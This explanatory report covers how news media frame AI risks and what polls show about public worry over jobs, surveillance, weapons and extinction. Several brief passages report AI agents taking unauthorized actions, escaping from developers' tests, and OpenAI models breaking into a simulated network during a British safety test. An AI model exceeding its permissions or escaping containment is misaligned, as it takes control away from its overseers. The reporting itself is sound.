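The charge came up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, called the episode "an op". It argued that Anthropic was about to sell shares and was falling behind OpenAI, that a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, and that regulation would shut out rivals. As evidence of staging, it pointed out that advocacy groups with a common donor, who was also an Anthropic investor, had reposted Coxon's message within minutes. This shows that the people involved belong to a small circle and know one another, but not that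 the company arranged the resignation, and Coxon denied coordinating it with anyone. The Daily Wire still concluded that the dangers deserve to be taken seriously.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes a better version of the complaint, focusing more on the social and financial ties among those giving the warnings than on sales. Much of the modern talk of extinction comes from two overlapping movements: the rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings and the online forum LessWrong, and the effective altruists, who try to direct charity to where it does the most good. A few rich donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have funded many of the organizations involved. The article argues that journalists who quote a warning should say who funds the person giving it. That is fair. Shared ties also matter when many people sign a warning. If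 350 signatories have read the same books and go to the same conferences, their agreement is weaker evidence than 350 separate judgments would be.

Neither complaint explains the older warnings. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to promote, and they wrote decades before LessWrong existed. Wiener turned down paid work to avoid spreading the technology. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and many of the academics who signed that year's statement study pandemics, climate change or nuclear weapons. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) quotes Coxon as insisting that "this is not a marketing stunt". Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns, said that many researchers believe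 the same. Coxon also claimed that executives sound calmer in public than in private, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were marketing, though this is one former employee's account of conversations nobody else can check.

A company's warnings can be both sincere and self-interested. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their agents' unauthorized actions, and that both were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time. The objection that warnings are hype is strongest where a company's word is the only evidence, as with the biological risk ratings, and weakest where outsiders can check for themselves. The NCSC and the FBI, which don't sell AI products, now report the kind of hacking that Brundage and colleagues described. Amodei, one of those 26 authors, was already working for OpenAI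 at the time and co-founded Anthropic three years later.

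## How are the risks framed in public debate, and does one crowd out another?

Most people hear about the dangers of AI from the news, where journalists decide which dangers to cover, whom to quote and where to put the blame. Since 2023, some critics have argued that talk of human extinction takes attention away from harm that AI is already doing. This claim is about both news coverage and its readers, so testing it requires counting what journalists publish and running experiments on the public.

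### How researchers measure frames

In the political scientist Robert Entman's widely used definition, a frame includes a moral judgement as well as the causes and remedies it picks out. Identifying all three in thousands of articles is hard, so most large studies only count which harms the articles mention.

Studies of AI news coverage differ in which articles they sample. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched a database of online news for 41 terms, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and found 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They dropped outlets that were not national news sites or had no usable rating for political bias. Most of the remaining articles were behind paywalls or no longer online, which left 42,853 from 27 countries, 43 percent of them American. In *How ChatGPT Changed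 the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) point out that the paywalled New York Times was the main source for six of the most comprehensive earlier studies, although the wider public mostly reads free sites.

Traditionally, two people code a text by hand. They label the same passages independently, using an agreed list of definitions, and then check how often their labels match. In the 27-country study, two of the researchers labelled 1,060 one-sentence statements of harm and agreed almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but the study had 47,731 statements to label.

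Topic models are much faster. They group articles by words that tend to occur together, without anyone defining the groups beforehand. But the resulting groups are subjects rather than frames. Ryazanov and colleagues criticize one such study whose "frames" had names like "AI & Healthcare", which could cover a medical success or a medical scandal.

Researchers now often use a language model for the labelling, which can take a sentence's meaning into account but makes errors of its own. Allaham and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose labels can be compared with their hand-coded sample. Human readers had labelled 38 statements in that sample as existential risks. GPT-4o identified about 36 of them but gave the same label to about 12 others, so its total was roughly 48, a quarter too many. It did far worse with statements that the human readers thought described no harm, recognizing only 5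 percent of them and labelling most of the rest as risks. The prompt printed in the paper also defines "existential_threats" as unequal access to AI, a definition that belongs to another category. GPT-4o probably based its choices on the label rather than the definition.

The choice of categories matters as much as the labelling. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied 12,385 articles reporting harm from AI, published over the same period in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time they used seven broad categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and GPT-4o matched the human labels much better. However, the category that includes loss of control, which appeared in 20 percent of the American articles, also includes ordinary malfunctions, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are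 easy to break. In the 27-country study, which gave existential risk its own category, the North American figure was 6.7 percent.

### Which dangers get covered

Across the 27 countries, about half of the articles that reported any harm mentioned what Allaham and colleagues call societal risks, mainly economic damage (25 percent) and deception (19 percent). Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13 percent, existential risk in 7 percent and environmental damage in 2 percent. If GPT-4o overcounted existential risk in the whole collection as it did in the sample, the true figure is closer to 6 percent. Among all the AI articles, including those that reported no harm, fewer than 3 percent mentioned an existential risk.

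The study's categories do not exactly match the five dangers that have drawn warnings since Wiener and Turing, but the hand-coded statements allow a rough comparison.

| Danger | Nearest categories | Statements (of 1,060) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Economic risks, including financial markets | 140 | 13.2% |
| Surveillance | Privacy; authoritarian use of AI | 87 | 8.2% |
| Extinction and loss of control | Existential risks | 38 | 3.6% |
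| Weapons and hacking | Violence and extremism; criminal activities | 23 | 2.2% |
| Pathogens | Part of violence and extremism | At most 12 | At most 1.1% |

The lower rows are less certain than the upper ones. Another 29 statements concerned security flaws in AI systems, and counting those as hacking would put weapons and hacking ahead of extinction. Either way, jobs got far more coverage than hacking, although forecasts of mass unemployment have a much worse record than forecasts about hacking. Pathogens hardly appeared. Coverage may have shifted since the articles end in October 2024, before AI companies began releasing models under special protections against biological misuse and before the wave of AI-assisted attacks in 2026.

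Emphasis also varies by country. In the six-country study, 45 percent of the South African articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm, compared with 25 percent of the Israeli ones. Malicious misuse, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared most often in Australia and Britain (39 and 38 percent) and least often in the United States (31 percent). In the larger study, existential risk had its highest share in Europe and the Middle East (9 percent) and its lowest in Africa. But the European sample includes only English-language press, and 87 percent of its articles came from Britain and Ireland.

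Within the United States, the politics of the outlet makes a difference, though not the one a reader might expect. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36 percent of their articles, while left-wing outlets did so in 25 percent. The articles themselves explain why. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested when she was eight months pregnant because facial recognition had matched her to a carjacking suspect. GPT-4o put all of this under one heading. (Right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the American articles, so their percentages are rough.)

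Allaham and colleagues found a similar split over safety. Left-wing outlets tended to describe AI as an unreliable product, while right-wing outlets were more likely to write about a loss of control over civilization. Counts of harms can't show such differences in framing.

### Who gets quoted

Ryazanov and colleagues looked more closely at the wording of 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles covered the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers used software to label the roles that words play in a sentence, such as the speaker and topic that go with the verb "warn". Linguists call these patterns frames too, but they are much smaller units than Entman's.

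After the launch, a larger share of sentences reported a statement or referred to a leader, which Ryazanov and colleagues take as a sign that journalists were relying more on executives, politicians and experts. Earlier research that they summarize found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space over 30 years of British and American coverage. Only 6 percent of the experts were women, and people from industry were overrepresented.

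Warnings tripled as a proportion of the labelled patterns. To see what the warnings were about, two readers coded 400 sentences that mentioned danger, half from before the launch and half from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but unspecified dangers also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16 to 31 percent by the other's.

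The launch of ChatGPT doesn't explain all of this. The second six months include the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause and end the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Some of the new warnings in the press were just reports of those documents.

### Counting incidents

News stories also feed the databases that governments consult to see how much harm AI is doing. One belongs to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. Its software searches for AI events in a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. By the start of December 2026, the database held a combined total of about 19,500 incidents (harm that has occurred) and hazards (harm that might occur).

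The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes have taken a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking one, and others come and go. The total number of incident reports has risen, but so has the amount of AI news. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes incidents as a falling share of all AI news, while a January talk on the same database, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), called the share stable. In either case, reports of incidents have grown no faster than AI news overall, which is evidence against the idea that the press has become steadily more alarmist since ChatGPT.

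The amount of harm is also hard to infer from the number of reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a rising count mixes changes in journalists' attention, the number of people using AI, and the rate of harm per use. If use triples while the rate of harm per use halves, incidents still rise by half.

The OECD's automatic labels also add noise. In the entries for 1 December 2026, the software classed Nvidia and SpaceX's plan to put a data centre in orbit as a hazard. It also labelled a British safety test, in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, as harm that had occurred.

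In the AI Incident Database, another news-based collection, reports of malicious use have grown the most, to eight times their 2022 level, TIME reported in January 2026. These were mainly scams and disinformation. Since 2023, reports about deepfake video have outnumbered those about self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Incident counts therefore provide a good deal of information about fraud but very little about pathogens or extinction, which don't produce a steady stream of small cases for journalists to report.

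### The usual story for each danger

Each of the five dangers has a familiar frame.

Weapons usually appear as an arms race between countries. The researchers who signed the open letter of 2015 used this frame to argue for a ban, but it serves the opposite case just as well, because a government that thinks it is in a race has a reason to build faster. National security has also had more appeal for one side of politics. A 2018 study of the British press, quoted in the six-country paper, found that right-leaning newspapers stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. (Researchers who looked at British headlines in 2023 found no strong divide.)

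Public debate usually frames the risk from pathogens as terrorism, in which a malicious outsider gets dangerous knowledge from a chatbot. The obvious remedy is then to control who can ask for what. A few left-wing American articles in the six-country study framed the risk this way. This framing leaves out laboratory accidents and draws attention away from less dramatic defences, such as vaccine factories and disease surveillance, which would help no matter who or what caused the outbreak.

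Stories about jobs are usually about inequality between workers who lose and owners who gain, and they point towards retraining, taxes or stronger unions as remedies. Stories about surveillance are about civil liberties, and they tend to involve an identifiable victim, such as Woodruff, and a public body that went too far. In the right's version, governments use AI to suppress conservative speech, so in principle left and right could both support legal limits on the same tools.

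The extinction frame features a runaway machine, familiar from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one participant observed that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, which doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. The frame also makes the machine the culprit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that organizations that describe AI in human terms can overstate its independence and obscure the decisions of the people who build and use it. That worry is close to the centre of the distraction debate.

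### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the linguist Emily Bender are among the best-known critics. When the call for a pause appeared in March 2023, they and two co-authors replied that the harms of AI come from what people and companies are doing now, including exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. In their view, talk of an AI apocalypse directs attention to imaginary machines and away from those responsible.

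The argument soon had establishment support. That June an editorial in *Nature*, which Price quotes and disputes, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The article also presents a complaint from the global South that wealthy countries can overlook people already suffering elsewhere when they treat extinction as the most important risk. It argues that even the usual list of immediate harms describes those people's situation badly.

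The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on several steps of cause and effect. For each way the talk might distract, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks whether the alleged effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it leaves less attention for present harms. One alleged effect is that warnings of doom increase hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the fear at the same time. Even if the warnings had brought in investment, it would not follow that anyone cared less about biased software. This is a fair reply to the claim about hype, but it doesn't settle whether extinction displaces other subjects in people's minds.

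Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about immediate harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated various outcomes, including how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter.

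People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not rate it as less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment they rated it as slightly more capable of doing so. Whatever they had read, people thought bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than catastrophe.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, about three or four would look significant by chance even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The effect did not appear again in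 the third and largest experiment. But half of the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

A more basic limit is that rating scales don't make people choose between risks. A participant can rate both extinction and bias a nine, while an editor has to choose which to put on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and offered them a petition to sign, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for months of news.

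In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said cautiously that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A LessWrong essay, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and treats the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones as false. It does make one good point in the study's favour: Hoes had publicly called existential risk "sci-fi doom", so she is unlikely to have set out to defend the people who warn of it.

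### A finite pool of worry, or of attention?

The critics' argument resembles an older idea in psychology, that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear pushes out an old one. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies how people think about climate change, used it in 2006 to help explain why global warming frightened so few people.

The Covid-19 pandemic gave everyone a large new worry at once, which let researchers test whether one worry crowds out another. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues measured attention separately from worry, and found that people paid less attention to climate change as they paid more to Covid, but did not worry about it less. This suggests that people have a finite amount of attention but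 a much less limited capacity for worry.

That fits the result of Hoes and Gilardi, who measured something close to worry. It also suggests that distraction could still happen wherever someone has to divide a fixed amount of space, time or money.

Crowding out is easiest to check in news coverage. Existential risk appeared in about 7 percent of articles on AI harm between 2022 and 2024, and economic damage in 25 percent, so extinction was clearly not crowding out everything else. These averages could hide weeks when it did, such as those around the statement of May 2023, and they count a front-page story the same as a brief item. Coverage of both specific and vague dangers grew after ChatGPT's release, but total coverage was then growing about sixfold, so editors had room for both. A better test would look at a period when AI coverage was flat or falling.

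The critics care more about legislators' time and research budgets, which are harder to study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts the Zurich experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can overlook documented harms. It concludes that the experiments count against the simple claim that individuals are distracted, but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. That seems right. Showing that institutions are distracted would require comparing, for example, the number of hearings on discriminatory software before and after extinction became a respectable topic, while accounting for everything else that changed in 2023.

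### Do concrete harms move people more?

Some people who fear extinction from AI now think they should talk about it less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want stronger regulation of AI, say in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But they argue that such warnings do not work on most other people, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

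Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons: people defend themselves against reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The first is the weakest, because it comes from terror management theory, and Many Labs 4, a large project to repeat one of that theory's classic experiments, failed to reproduce the effect. They also mention a case that seems not to fit, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did change opinions. They answer that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many could remember the bombing of cities in the Second World War. But if that explains why the film worked, the obstacle for extinction by AI is its lack of precedent rather than the subject of mass death.

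Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children were also near the top. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

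This kind of test ranks messages well because people can't rate everything highly, but for the same reason it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message persuades nobody or nearly everybody. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well, and the low score for mental health came largely from a single line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Picking a message in a survey also takes much less effort than calling a member of Congress.

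The researchers' focus groups complicate the survey result for jobs. Participants cared a great deal about work but rarely connected their own prospects with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs can therefore do well in a survey without leading to a campaign. The case for talking about children is stronger. All three messages about children did well, and American searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero for years, rose in late August 2025 when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. This is a single episode, and searching is a weaker political act than voting, but it is evidence of behavior beyond survey answers.

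This is consistent with the Zurich experiments, since reading about extinction can raise people's estimate of the danger without making them want to do anything about it. The ranking may also be out of date. In October 2025 loss of control was still mostly abstract, and the news of agents escaping from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests came the following year.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people who mobilize over jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. Whether they are right depends on which rules people demand. A law requiring companies to test every powerful model before release could help with several dangers, but a ban on companion chatbots for children would not stop someone from designing a pathogen.

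## How worried is the public, and why do polls disagree?

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirteen months earlier, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and only 16 percent picked AI. Opinion shifted between the two polls, but most of the gap comes from differences between their questions.

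### What people say about each danger

Pollsters ask about jobs more than about any other AI risk. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, in which 71 percent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and only 5 percent expected more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, found that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a lower figure, 58 percent, when it asked 1,320 adults in June and July about AI's impact on employment over ten years. But that question also let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 23 percent did.

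None of these questions measures fear of mass unemployment, because someone who expects slightly fewer jobs by 2046 gives the same answer as someone who expects a collapse. A British survey came closer to measuring it. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (May 2026) reported that six in ten people thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and half expected its impact to be worse than a normal recession. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* adds that 57 percent expected widespread unemployment.

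People are much less worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 30 percent of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier.

The most useful survey on weapons and surveillance is YouGov (2026), which asked 1,099 Americans between 31 March and 2 April how concerned they were about 15 possible results of AI. Each person saw ten, so about 730 people answered for each result. Of those asked, 76 percent were concerned about the replacement of human jobs, 75 percent about "an increase in the power of surveillance states", and 72 percent about "the creation of harmful weapons".

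Americans divide more evenly on more specific questions. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 45 percent supported the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes and 44 percent opposed it. A majority, 51 percent, opposed letting the military use AI to select weapons targets, while 36 percent supported it. But only 3 percent of YouGov's respondents trusted the military's AI systems more than its leaders to make decisions about deadly force.

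Pollsters seldom ask about pathogens. YouGov's list of 15 results does not mention them. The nearest items are harmful weapons and "the facilitation of criminal activities" (69 percent), and those answers do not show whether the public shares the biosecurity researchers' fears.

YouGov asked the same sample how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The gap between this and the other dangers was wider in the share who were very concerned, which was 18 percent for the end of the human race, 44 percent for weapons, 45 percent for jobs and 52 percent for surveillance states.

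### Nine answers about extinction

Other polls ask how likely extinction is rather than how people feel about it. YouGov asked this in 2023, and in April of that year Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 2,444 Americans similar questions about extinction by specific dates. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a more recent poll of 3,008 registered voters. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asks people to name the causes of extinction themselves. The table orders the polls from prompted concern to unprompted mention.

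| What people said | Poll | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 73% |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov | March–April 2026 | 45% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity (no deadline) | YouGov | 2023 | 44% |
| Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | Jain | May–June 2026 | 27% |
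| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 22% |
| The same within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 9% |
| AI among up to three most likely causes, chosen from a list | YouGov | August 2025 | 16% |
| AI the single most likely cause, chosen from a list | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 4% |
| AI among three causes that people named unprompted | Existential Risk Observatory | August 2026 | 34% |

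The top two figures both measure concern but differ by 28 points. Quinnipiac's wording is much easier to accept, because it refers to AI only as a potential threat to survival, whereas YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18 percent chose, while only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding the undecided raises YouGov's figure to 54 percent and Quinnipiac's to 74, which narrows the gap to 20 points. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real change in opinion, since Quinnipiac's poll came out six months later, after a summer of news about AI agents escaping from tests.

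People can also be very concerned about something without expecting it, as a homeowner can be about fire. Rethink Priorities points out that people who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72 percent said only a little or not at all.

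Answers depend heavily on the deadline in the question. The share who thought extinction at least moderately likely rose from 9 to 22 percent when Rethink Priorities extended the period from 10 years to 50. YouGov set no deadline in 2023, so its 44 percent includes people thinking of the distant future.

The two surveys also used different answer scales. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", which does not count towards its 9 or 22 percent, while YouGov's 44 percent includes everyone who chose "somewhat likely". A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty could reasonably pick either phrase. The 44 percent for AI is also less striking because YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen "somewhat likely" readily. In the same survey, 62 percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25 percent thought the same of an alien invasion.

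Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, which psychologists call *acquiescence*. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent did. When other people were given the opposite statement, 57 percent agreed with it. The King's survey is open to the same problem. Nearly six in ten Britons agreed with Amodei's forecast about entry-level office work, but a respondent who has never thought about the matter may defer to a chief executive. Questions about concern carry a milder version of this risk, because they mention the danger before respondents have thought of it themselves, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy reply.

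How a poll describes AI can affect the answers. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described it as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9 percent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll put the figure at 48 percent. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase made people think of hostile machines, but the two polls also offered different answer options.

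People don't always answer consistently, either. In February 2026, 41 percent of 2,177 Americans told YouGov they were concerned that *a technology* would end the human race. AI is a technology, so that figure should be at least as high as the 45 percent who were concerned about AI a month later. The difference is within sampling error, but naming a specific technology may make the danger easier to imagine.

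Questions that make people choose from a list give the lowest figures. An August 2025 poll listed AI alongside nuclear war (chosen by 55 percent), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). When Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice, AI's share was lower, at 4 percent. Most respondents thought something else was more likely to kill everyone, but they could still have thought AI was dangerous.

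Questions about likelihood are the best guide to how many Americans expect AI to wipe out humanity, and the most recent puts the figure at 27 percent. The 73 percent is better read as a measure of unease. Still, the answers are not random. Annenberg asked the same 1,241 people twice, several months apart, about AI's overall impact on the country. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, as you would expect if most people had a real but loosely held opinion.

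### Who thinks of AI without a prompt?

The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Anyone who names AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" alone is too vague to count. The share counted as aware rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in August 2026.

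A sample of 300 people is small, so some of this movement could be luck. If each survey had 300 respondents chosen at random, the standard error of a share *p* (roughly, how far it typically strays from the true figure by chance) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/300). For the last two surveys, that gives:

- December 2025: √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300) = 0.025
- August 2026: √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300) = 0.027
- The difference between them: √(0.025² + 0.027²) = 0.037

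The 10-point rise is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. If awareness had not changed, fewer than one in a hundred pairs of surveys would show a difference that large. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 to 17 points, so awareness almost certainly rose in this population, but perhaps by much less than 10 points. By the same method, the earlier rise from 12 to 15 percent could easily be chance.

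Awareness grew by about 1.25 points a month in the first four months after ChatGPT's release, by less than half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month again in 2026.

This calculation accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for sampling from an unusual group. The respondents come from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They spend a lot of time online and probably hear more about AI than other Americans. If so, 34 percent is too high for the country as a whole. The rise is more reliable than the 34 percent figure, but only if the mix of people on Prolific stayed about the same between surveys.

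One comparison suggests that the panel does overrepresent people who think of AI. In August 2025, 16 percent of YouGov's respondents picked AI from a list. Four months later, 24 percent of the Observatory's respondents mentioned it without being prompted. Naming AI would normally raise the figure, though YouGov's list also named competing answers such as asteroids and volcanoes. Rethink Priorities also recruited through Prolific, but it estimated opinion within each demographic group and then weighted the groups to match the population. This corrects for an excess of graduates, for example, but not for graduates on the panel being more interested in computers than other graduates are.

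The question is also less open-ended than it looks, because it brings up extinction itself and leaves three blanks to fill even for a person who thinks extinction almost impossible. The Observatory admits that some participants don't take its questions seriously, and that the 34 percent means little by itself. That figure measures how many people connect AI with extinction, which is weaker than believing that AI will cause it.

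Between 2023 and 2026, more people had apparently heard the argument that AI could end the human race, but the share who said they were worried did not grow. YouGov found 46 percent concerned about this in 2023. The figure was 36 percent in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and 45 percent in spring 2026. Over about the same period, unprompted mentions doubled from 12 to 24 percent.

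### Age, sex and party

The clearest change has been among young Americans. In 2021, 31 percent of adults under 30 told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and by June 2026, 55 percent did. Among all adults, the share rose from 37 to 52 percent, but almost all of that increase came by 2023.

Polls disagree about whether young people are also more pessimistic about jobs. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 81 percent of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008) expected fewer opportunities, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers. But CBS News (2026) found in a May survey of 2,064 adults that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Pew found no real difference among people under 65. Its sample is the largest of the three, which matters because an age group in an ordinary poll may contain only 200 people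 and have a margin of error of 7 points or more. The safest conclusion is that young people have become about as worried as older people.

Women worry more about AI than men do. In March, 44 percent of American women were very concerned, compared with 32 percent of men. In Britain, King's College London found that 44 percent of women disagreed that AI is positive for humanity and only 18 percent agreed, while men were more evenly divided. But it is hard to predict how concerned a particular person is from such differences. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research, found that demographic characteristics together explained only 8 percent of the variation in how concerned people were.

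People who use AI a lot are more hopeful about it in general but more worried that it could end humanity. In Annenberg's survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. In a 2023 YouGov poll, however, 63 percent of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used it. Using AI may make its power more believable, or people who follow technology may both use AI and read warnings about it.

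Liberals have become much more worried that AI will end humanity, while conservatives' views have barely changed. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this. In 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. One plausible reason is that President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and partisans often adopt their leaders' positions. Much of the change is probably recent, because YouGov's figure for all respondents in the spring was no higher than in 2023.

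Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI in general than in whether they worry. In March, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned, and 49 percent of Democrats but 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar split in September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

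Asking people to choose from a list of threats can reverse the party gap. In August 2025, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats picked AI as one of their three choices for a probable cause of extinction. Republicans had more choices left for AI because only 12 percent of them picked climate change, compared with 56 percent of Democrats.

### Britain and the rest of the world

Britons share the American worry about work. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that half of Britons said AI first made them think of everyday matters such as jobs, even in the week of the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, when human survival was all over the news. Only 18 percent thought first of the risk to humanity. Party politics may matter less in Britain than in the United States, since NatCen, a British research institute, found that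 digital skills and income may influence attitudes to regulation more than political orientation does.

People in Nigeria, Brazil and much of Asia, including India and Vietnam, tend to be more optimistic about AI than Americans and Britons. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese and 80 percent of Indonesian respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because online surveys in poorer countries mostly reach educated city dwellers, who may have more to gain from AI than other people there.

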